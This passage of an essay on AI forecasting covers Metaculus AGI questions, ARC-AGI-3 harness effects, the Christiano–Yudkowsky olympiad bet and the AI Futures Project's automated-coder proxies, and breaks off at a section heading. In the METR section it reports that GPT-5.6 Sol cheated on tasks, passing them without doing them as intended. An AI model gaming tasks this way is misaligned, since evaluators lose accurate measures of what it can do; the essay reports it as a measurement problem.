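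A fourth participant had answered without reading the criteria, giving perhaps 40% for their own idea of AGI. When someone pointed out the actual criteria, the participant thought 50% or more was fair. Some people may therefore also be forecasting the question's title instead of its rules. Nobody knows how common this is among Metaculus forecasters, but "general AI" is much easier to remember than the detailed criteria.

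On the strong question, doubts about AI development seem to matter more. Metaculus lets readers vote on "key factors" that might move the date. In the March 2026 copy, the most popular were a Chinese war with Taiwan (84 votes) and strong American regulation of AI companies (52). None of the listed factors was about whether anyone would run the tests. The votes are crude evidence, and the labels beside them look unreliable, since a collapse in AI funding is labelled as making AGI come earlier.

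The change in autumn 2026 also suggests that capability mattered. If forecasters had worried only about whether anybody would bother with an old Atari game, a better model should have moved the weak date much less. It might have moved it a little, because a model that needs less help makes the experiment cheaper to run.

In the October 2026 copy, the weak question's lower quartile was 23 September 2026, a month before the copy was made. This could be sensible, because Metaculus dates the milestone from the first public description of the system, even if the judges accept it later. A forecaster can therefore believe that a qualifying system is already public and awaiting a ruling. But some of these forecasts are probably old. The same page had a lower quartile of 10 July 2026 for the launch of a government megaproject to build AGI, and forecasters would be unlikely to miss such a launch.

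Both questions can resolve without anyone running the tests, if a system's developers make a credible, confident statement that it meets the criteria. OpenAI could probably settle several of the points in one blog post, but an AI company has little commercial reason to announce that its model would have won a defunct prize. Greg Brockman's remark that for him AGI had arrived doesn't count, because he did not claim that Astra could meet these criteria. Under the earlier wording of the strong question, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts could also resolve it by majority vote.

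### One model, two scores on one day

Even when someone runs a test, the result can depend heavily on the setup. A language model by itself only turns an input into an output. To play a game, it needs a *harness*, which is software that sends it the state of the game, carries out the moves it outputs and determines what information from earlier turns it can use.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and goals, and their score depends partly on how many actions they need. People can solve all the games. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published scores for GPT-6 Astra using two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The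 Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses "compaction" to shorten long conversations so that the model can continue from earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
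| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At high effort, switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raised Astra's score by 45 percentage points. Astra scored far higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. A forecast of "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would have been correct using the adapter but still undecided using the Standard harness.

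Both scores are real. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and that harness allows a fair comparison between companies. But people playing the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it seems reasonable to let a model do the same. Which harness to use depends on whether we want to compare models under the same conditions or find out what a company's full product can do.

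Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an enormous improvement, but much of the apparent jump came from the harness. TNW had published the misleading comparison itself. OpenAI had already reported in July that preserving the reasoning and turning on compaction tripled its ARC-AGI-3 scores.

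OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and effectively reached human parity, but those levels come from the adapter runs. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

The weak question has the same gap in its wording. The rules for *Montezuma's Revenge* limit the hours of play and the controls but don't specify a harness. In another ARC-AGI-3 setup that allowed Astra to run code, it wrote separate programs for finding its way through a maze, fighting and predicting the movements of patrols. A model that did this in *Montezuma's Revenge* would probably count as unified, because it wrote the tools itself, but a strict reader could call those programs specialised sub-systems.

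### Precise criteria and what they cost

Detailed criteria, despite their problems, are usually better than none. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, looks at the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The October 2026 edition makes nine predictions for the next 12 months, and the last is "AGI 2027". Benaich graded the previous year's ten predictions, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and his rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to be graded on all of them. But Lee points out that "AGI 2027" comes with no definition, so it has no conditions to grade. If we borrow the criteria of the strong Metaculus question, the Metaculus community gives the prediction less than a 25% chance of coming true by the end of 2027.

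Under the Metaculus criteria, people who disagree about AGI can still agree that no one has publicly demonstrated a robot building the model Ferrari. A researcher who thinks the weak milestone has already been reached knows exactly what to demonstrate.

One drawback of a precise test is that it becomes outdated. The weak question's author chose benchmarks that were hard for AI in 2020, and developers have little reason to keep running the ones that have become too easy for their models. The forecast then increasingly depends on whether anyone still cares about the test. Forecasters can also be right in substance but wrong under the question's exact wording, which is irritating. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus constantly catch people out by gaming resolution criteria.

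Metaculus accepts an "equivalent" model car, a "comparable" data set or a "sufficiently similar" Turing test, so a question can still be resolved if its original test is no longer available. But someone has to decide what counts as similar, so neither question fully passes the clarity test. A question writer could avoid some of this ambiguity by naming a replacement test in advance and fixing the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. She could also ask for two dates, one for when an AI *could* pass and another for when somebody publishes the result. The second would be easy to check, and the difference between them would show how much of the delay forecasters expect to come from the testing itself.

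## The bet on a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad

AI companies have little reason to show that a model can play *Montezuma's Revenge*, but several wanted a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. In early 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their probabilities that an AI would win one by 2025, with Christiano at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. In July 2025, two AI systems scored high enough for a gold medal.

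The two men disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Neither cared much about the olympiad itself, but it was the best near-term test of their disagreement they could find.

### Two views of takeoff

Christiano expects AI to become more useful in fairly small steps. Because many companies will be investing heavily, any extremely powerful system should have slightly weaker predecessors that already do much the same things and earn a lot of money. The world economy would then grow noticeably faster before AI far surpassed people.

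Yudkowsky expects a threshold in how widely AI systems generalise or how well they improve themselves. A system that crosses it could far surpass people very quickly, even if earlier systems shared most of its technology and had little effect on the world. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny increase in how fast neutrons multiply can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. Until a system crosses the threshold, he thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep economic growth close to normal.

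### The search for a disagreement

These views imply similar predictions for the next few years, even though they differ enormously about the eventual outcome. In a transcribed conversation from September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed several possible bets without settling on one. Christiano predicted that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, would start small and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, so he had little to bet on.

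Economic growth looked like a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would fit Christiano's view of the future. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the world ended. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano later offered a version based on a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, and admitted that its terms for paying Yudkowsky were rather arbitrary.

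A later transcript, by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, shows why test scores didn't help much either. Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, suggested betting on how many benchmarks in a basket would rise above their trends. Yudkowsky replied that he also believed in benchmark trends, partly because researchers work to raise whatever score people are tracking. He expected that he and Christiano would extrapolate the same graph and each claim that his own theory had predicted the result.

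They also considered the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. He soon added that such a proof would not surprise him much, because he did not know where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things AI might do.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about results that already existed. In November 2021, Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from unusually little play, might falsify Christiano's view. They discussed an estimate that it was about four times as efficient as its predecessor. Christiano said that a jump of this size was not shocking on a problem few people had worked on, but that a similar jump in a crowded, valuable field would seriously challenge his view. This matters for the olympiad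 bet because few people had worked on automated theorem proving either.

### The terms, and where 8% and 16% came from

An olympiad has six problems, worth seven points each, which contestants solve in two sessions of four and a half hours. The terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* required an AI built before the contest to win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI researchers. That competition also required developers to release their system publicly, but Christiano and Yudkowsky dropped this condition. According to a commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would concede whether the AI worked in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check.

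Yudkowsky's estimate began as a response to Metaculus, whose forecasters gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025 and a median date of 2039. He thought the chance was at least twice as high. Christiano started at 4%. He then went through ten past olympiads and found two in which he could imagine a machine winning gold and four in which it would be tough but possible, since in some years solving four problems is enough for gold. That raised his estimate to 8%. He kept a separate estimate of 4% for solving the hardest problem, chosen by a rule that usually selects problem 6.

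Neither probability came from a theory of takeoff, and the two were for slightly different events. Yudkowsky gave 16% for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's 8% required an AI built before that summer's contest. On Manifold, Christiano called this the largest point of confusion. The extra months probably account for only a small part of the gap between the probabilities, though the gap was itself small.

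### How far the result should move anyone

The likelihood ratio for a gold medal is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, which Christiano described as one bit of credit. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit.

| | Gold by 2025 | No gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's probability | 16% | 84% |
| Christiano's probability | 8% | 92% |
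| Likelihood ratio, Yudkowsky to Christiano | 2 | 0.91 |
| Weight on Yudkowsky, starting from 50% | 67% | 48% |
| Weight on Yudkowsky, starting from 10% | 18% | 9% |

Someone who initially gave Yudkowsky 10% of the weight would need to see him win seven independent bets of this size before giving him more than 90%. Christiano said at the time that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

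Even a factor of two may be too much. One commenter on the bet thought 1.05 was closer, because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed, moved the suggestion that Yudkowsky should get twice his weight to a footnote, and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

Yudkowsky also won partly by being less certain. A forecaster who thinks the future is hard to predict will give a higher probability to events that seem unlikely. Saying 16% instead of 8% gains one bit when the event happens and loses about an eighth of a bit when it doesn't, so it scores better overall if more than about one in nine such events happen. We can't tell from a single gold medal whether they happen that often.

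### Other forecasters did worse

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast various risks to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an AI gold medal by 2025 a 2.3% chance and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Yudkowsky's probability was therefore about 7 times the superforecasters', a much larger ratio than the one between his probability and his opponent's.

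They also underestimated AI on three other tests:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio, experts to superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence for the experts because the results aren't independent. A person who underestimates language models in general will be wrong about all four. The low estimates of AI's progress in mathematics were still clearly wrong. Two of the four tests are mathematical, and the superforecasters gave each of those outcomes less than a 10% chance.

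Some people had expected a gold medal. Soon after it opened, the Manifold market on the bet was at 58%, until one trader bet it down to 40%. The market had few traders and used play money, so these figures are weak evidence that anyone had a good model of the question.

### July 2025

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July 2025. According to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, an experimental language model worked on the official problems under the contestants' time limits, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind announced its own result on Monday, using an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both models scored 35 out of 42, solving problems 1 to 5 and failing on problem 6. OpenAI had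 three former medallists grade its proofs, while the olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's. Google's score therefore has more independent backing, but both companies published their solutions for anyone to check.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had reached silver by solving four problems. Willison notes that people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and that the systems took up to three days on some of them. Christiano had said in advance that a silver medal would not change his mind.

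The 2025 gold settled the bet. The Manifold market was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. According to a later comment under Christiano's post, it resolved "yes" with his confirmation. Another reader commented that they had by then lost track of which models of the world the disagreement had come from.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little about progress, because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had done. Five correct solutions were just enough for gold. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold or shown that they could do something new. Christiano had worried about this kind of luck when he doubled his estimate. His prediction about the hardest problem did better, since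 his rule for identifying it selects problem 6 for 2025, which the models did not solve.

### Does it bear on sudden takeoff?

The factor of two compares two forecasters. To learn about takeoff, we need to know how much more likely an early gold medal would be if takeoff were going to be sudden. Christiano's post contains enough to work out his answer. He said that gold might raise his probability of a "hard" (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of

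$$\frac{0.50/0.50}{0.30/0.70} \approx 2.3$$

He also said it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. These updates are meaningful, but they would leave him undecided about takeoff and still doubtful that transformative AI will arrive by 2040. He said he would update somewhat less if the AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

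His reason was that an early gold would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and less on the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning. The same post gives reasons to doubt that the medal is strong evidence about this. Christiano called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so fast progress there is weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. The field also had hardly any earlier trend against which to judge a sudden jump.

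Whether progress was sudden even in mathematics depends on which systems we follow. Language models seem to have improved abruptly. In spring 2025, a commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* cited a paper in which leading language models scored under 5% on the American olympiad, which helps select the US team. A few months later, two language models scored 83% at the international one. But the best AI system of any kind went only from four problems solved in 2024 to five in 2025. Christiano had predicted this sort of argument in 2021, while discussing a Go-playing program. He expected to say that the program was close to the trend, and he expected Yudkowsky to say that nobody had been measuring the trend beforehand.

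Two companies using somewhat different methods solved the same five problems, which fits Christiano's view slightly better than Yudkowsky's. A single laboratory far ahead of everyone else would have resembled the lone prototype that Yudkowsky thinks could start a takeoff. The announcements came within days of each other only because both companies were tested on the same exam, but both had the ability by then.

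### General ability and economic effect

A narrow program could have been enough to win the bet. One commenter, who had served on the jury of another hard mathematics contest, pointed out that the 2015 olympiad had two geometry problems and an equation problem well suited to specialised solvers. A program built for such problems might have scored 35 points that year without solving the difficult combinatorics in problem 6.

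How the AI won therefore matters more than the medal for judging its general ability. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company did not use "narrow, task-specific methodology". If so, the model could write long, correct proofs without much special preparation for olympiads, which the public models of the time could not do reliably. A commenter on *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* thought that Google had engineered its system more specifically for the task, which would make its success weaker evidence of general ability. OpenAI's claim is more interesting, but the company benefits if people believe it.

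A gold medal is almost no evidence about AI's effect on the economy. Nobody pays for solutions to olympiad problems, and Christiano had listed the low economic impact of theorem proving among the reasons the bet tested so little. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2035 could have given a gold medal the same probability as someone who expects AI to change the economy very little.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament checks more directly whether success with such questions shows who is right about the long run. Across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, people's accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Most of those questions were not about AI, so accuracy on AI questions could still correlate with views on AI risk, but the result is a good reason not to treat the winner of one olympiad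 bet as an authority on takeoff.

### A famous target attracts effort

For an AI to win gold, somebody had to try. A rough way to write the forecast is

$$P(\text{gold}) = P(\text{serious attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{serious attempt})$$

Suppose two forecasters agree that a serious attempt would have a 20% chance of success. If one thinks there is a 40% chance of such an attempt and the other thinks 80%, they will give 8% and 16%, exactly the figures in the bet. They could agree completely about how hard the mathematics is and disagree only about what AI companies will find worth doing. (The 20%, 40% and 80% are invented, since neither man broke his number down this way.)

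AI companies had plenty of motivation to try for a gold medal. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the interviewer recalls that an olympiad gold was already on the slides when Sam Altman pitched OpenAI to investors in 2021, and says everyone in AI had been chasing one. Wei says that a colleague asked him in his first week at the company when a model would win gold, and that he thought 2025 was really unlikely. Christiano had foreseen in 2021 that even a bronze medal might bring enough publicity to motivate a larger effort, and that a company could keep trying each year until it got an easy set of problems.

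If companies concentrate on the tasks that people have bet on, AI will master those tasks earlier than equally difficult ones that nobody is watching, which makes a famous target a biased sample of AI's abilities. Yudkowsky made a similar point about benchmarks, that scores often stay on trend but stop tracking the ability they were supposed to measure. We could test for this by giving the model that took the olympiad unpublicised problems of similar difficulty. A much lower score would suggest that the preparation had been specific to olympiads.

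Choosing a famous contest has advantages too. The olympiad sets new problems every year, so they can't already be in the training data, and it takes place whether or not AI companies are interested.

A short deadline can also make a famous target less likely to be reached. Yudkowsky put the chance of a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if advanced AI takes relatively long to arrive, and 40% if it arrives within about five years. He thought people would be less likely to get around to it in the faster scenario.

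## Automated coding, dated by task length, speed-up and revenue

AI companies need a huge amount of software, much of it for building the next generation of AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will be able to write that software without human programmers. The group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development.

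The group calls its milestone the automated coder. Kokotajlo (2026) defines it in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model uses a more exact definition, under which an automated coder placed in the present day and given 5% of the company's computing power would get as much coding done as the company's human programmers working without AI.

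This doesn't require AI to beat people at every coding task, and nobody has to lose a job. It's also hard to observe, because a company that has both programmers and AI never has to choose between them. The group therefore dates the milestone with a proxy, a measurable quantity that is growing and that should reach some particular level at about the time the automated coder arrives. If the quantity is $x_0$ today, doubles every $d$ months and has to reach the level $L$, the wait is

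$$\text{wait} = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{L}{x_0}\right)$$

The group has used three proxies: the length of tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Each one requires guessing $L$.

The full model uses the proxy to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and projects when a leading company will have that much. The projection allows for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI speeding up the research. The group runs many simulations with different settings. Only some of these settings come from data, and each forecaster adjusts the result by judgement. In December 2025, for example, Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly because the model might contain mistakes or leave out a shortage of training data.

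### Task length

METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail more often at longer ones. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so that for a task that takes a person time $t$,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $h_{50}$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter, a quarter as long if $\beta$ is 1. Both horizons are measured by how long tasks take humans, not how long the AI works, and the AI may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

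Suppose METR's 80% horizon starts at 3 hours and 6 minutes in mid-April 2026 and doubles every four months, and that a year has 2,000 working hours. A one-year horizon is about 645 times as long, so reaching it takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months. A three-year horizon takes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

| 80% horizon required | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
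|---|---|---|
| 1 month | March 2028 | October 2027 |
| 1 year | May 2029 | May 2028 |
| 3 years | December 2029 | July 2028 |
| 100 years | August 2031 | January 2029 |
| Any length | never | August 2029 |

The right-hand column is an example of superexponential growth (the 10% is invented). The first $n$ doublings take $4(1-0.9^n)/0.1$ months, which never exceeds 40. Every date is earlier than in the middle column, and the required level matters much less. Raising it from one month to 100 years adds about 41 months in the middle column but only about 14 in the right-hand one.

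Kokotajlo favours superexponential growth for a theoretical reason. He thinks a model's horizon is most naturally interpreted as the task length beyond which you would be better off hiring a person. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI will ever exist, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially or jump.

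That seems right, but it doesn't tell us when the bend begins. The trend did get steeper after 2024, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo thought this was more likely a temporary effect. Companies had started using far more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and they couldn't keep increasing it at that pace. His date for the automated coder depended heavily on whether the bend had begun. With his other settings unchanged, switching from superexponential to exponential growth moved the date from about 2029 to 2034. Exponential growth with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

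### Three years of work, or one?

In December, Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. His median estimate was three years at 80% success. In April 2026 he cut that to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the same update, he moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

It would be easy to conclude that the date moved because he lowered the bar. But he also switched to a revised version of METR's task set, added three newly tested models, and cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. With the simple formula and the same starting point as before, we can change the requirement and the doubling time separately:

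| Wait from a 3.1-hour horizon | Doubling time 5.5 months | Doubling time 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year requirement | 60 months | 44 months |
| One-year requirement | 51 months | 37 months |

Together, the two changes bring the forecast forward by about 23 months. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine months, depending on which change we make first, and the faster trend for the rest. With superexponential growth, the requirement's share would be even smaller. So the new data probably caused most of the shift, although these figures don't come from the model itself.

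Lifland's forecast suggests the same thing. Kokotajlo reports no change to Lifland's requirement, yet Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, after he cut his doubling time to 4.5 months. The comparison is imperfect because a faster trend saves more months for someone who starts out expecting a longer wait.

Some of the "new data" came from remeasuring old models. METR's revised task set showed a faster trend than the previous one, even without the three new models.

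It is reasonable to revise the required horizon. If a model with a horizon of several hours turns out to be more useful than expected, an automated coder may need a shorter horizon than we thought. But a reader who sees only the new median can't tell how much of the change comes from a new view of AI progress and how much comes from the revised requirement.

### Where METR's measure gave out

Longer tasks are much more expensive to build, and METR has to pay skilled people to do them. Kokotajlo worried in December that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027. In May 2026, METR said that its existing tasks already gave unreliable estimates above 16 hours.

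OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then made the problem much worse by cheating, which here means passing a task without doing it as intended. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored. An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Counting it as a failure would normally give the lowest horizon, because the model gets no credit even for tasks it might have completed honestly.

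The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Kokotajlo's median had moved by roughly the same amount in April. METR didn't regard the figures as robust.

METR's current tasks are too short to show whether a model has reached the one-year (2,000-hour) horizon that Kokotajlo requires. They also can't easily show whether horizon growth has become superexponential, since that would be clearest at long horizons.

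He also complained that the people who did the longer tasks seemed to be more skilled on average than those who did the shorter ones. The curve can also give a model a *shorter* horizon when it improves on some tasks and gets no worse at the others. He guessed that neither problem made a huge difference in practice.

### Succeeding half the time, at work that is easy to check

People pay a lot of attention to the 50% horizon, even though a programmer who failed at half of her assignments would not keep her job for long. One reason is that it is easier to measure than a 99% horizon, where a few broken tasks could determine the result. Also, if the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, either one will show the trend. The AI Futures Project still states its requirement at 80%.

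A 50% success rate is more useful than it sounds when someone can easily check the result, because three independent attempts give a 7-in-8 chance that at least one works. But attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason, and for a lot of work it is hard to tell which attempt succeeded.

The choice of success rate can greatly change the length of an AI's time horizon. If an AI had the same chance of ruining a task in every hour of work, its 90% horizon would be about a seventh of its 50% horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. This much wider gap suggests that the AI fails at certain tasks whatever their length, and a company that laid off its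 programmers would still have to get those tasks done.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also explains that easy checking helps so much because the AI can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and keep going for a very long time. It notices its mistakes, so they are seldom fatal. In two large software projects, an AI working almost alone did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. On a hard AI research task, it made only a few days to just over a week of progress. It was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

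Redwood Research estimates that the 50% horizon on these easily checked tasks is around 20 times as long as on METR's set. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's set. METR's figure could therefore be too low or too high, depending on which kind of work the automated coder most needs to do.

Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI's horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict.

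A forecaster can allow for a constant gap by raising the requirement. If real work is three times as hard as METR's tasks, she triples the required horizon and adds six months to her date. A growing gap is more serious because the doubling time is then wrong for the work that matters, and the error grows the further ahead she extrapolates. In March, Redwood Research didn't think the gap for internal company tasks was growing rapidly. Naam has newer data, but it covers only a few months and includes little or nothing from Anthropic, so it isn't yet clear that the gap will keep growing.

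### How much faster programmers work

Kokotajlo said in December that, if he had the data, he would rather extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made coding uplift its preferred proxy and added a third proxy based on revenue.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was currently 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. This gives

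$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

or about May 2028. Here is what happens if we change one number at a time:

| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Excess uplift doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |

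The full model gives an uplift of 32 in the median case. The choice between 20 and 32 matters much less than the choice between one month and 100 years for task length. A high level is also to be expected, because programmers who still have to do a tenth of the original work by hand, at their old speed, can't become more than ten times faster overall. An uplift of 20 means that at most a twentieth of the work is left for them.

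The current uplift is the main uncertainty. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks the study underestimated the effect, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 is the average from an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026. People are bad at judging their own uplift, and an earlier METR study found that developers systematically overestimated it.

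The trend is also hard to measure. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean its excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because the company's latest model was above its long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Better studies may not arrive soon. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on how long each task takes.

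### Company revenue

Revenue is much easier to measure than uplift when companies publish it. In December, the AI Futures Project did a simple extrapolation from the leading AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this some weight, but pointed out that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector has eventually levelled off.

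The August version is more careful. It relates the revenue of the leading AI developer to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The group expected revenue growth to slow soon and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year. This lets the group estimate when the developer's revenue will reach the level the forecasters associate with an automated coder.

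Nobody has a good way to choose that level. Suppose one forecaster thinks the leading company's revenue has to grow 20-fold and another thinks 100-fold (both numbers are invented). If revenue grows sixfold a year, the first expects to wait 20 months and the second 31. Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how a company divides its computing power between serving customers and research. A company might have an automated coder months before selling it, in which case revenue would lag behind the milestone.

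Kokotajlo was struck that all three proxies gave basically the same date for the automated coder, and this made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the proxies are only used to estimate how much effective compute the milestone needs, and the rest of the model is the same in all three cases. An error in its projections of computing power, for example, would shift all three dates together. The group also admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards settings that confirmed its existing views, though it tried to choose them without looking at the results.

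He also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress continued at 75% of its pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. Overall, the August update made the group's dates only slightly earlier.

### As fast as technically feasible

In the August update, the forecasters also decided that from then on their forecasts would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The group's documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some had assumed it wouldn't happen.

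A forecast that assumes no slowdown is useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, because it describes what would happen otherwise. It's less useful to someone who wants to know when the milestone will happen, because the overall median is later, as with the expert panel's conditional date for AGI. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance by mid-2028 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays the milestone beyond that date, the overall probability of reaching it by then is 35%.

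The condition also makes a miss harder to interpret. Failing to reach an automated coder by mid-2028 counts against the forecast if there has been no slowdown, but not if there has been a long international pause. Cases like the temporary pauses in training at AI companies in 2026 fall in between. The forecasters could avoid an argument later by deciding now how long a pause must be to count, and how many months it adds to the deadline.

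### The November update

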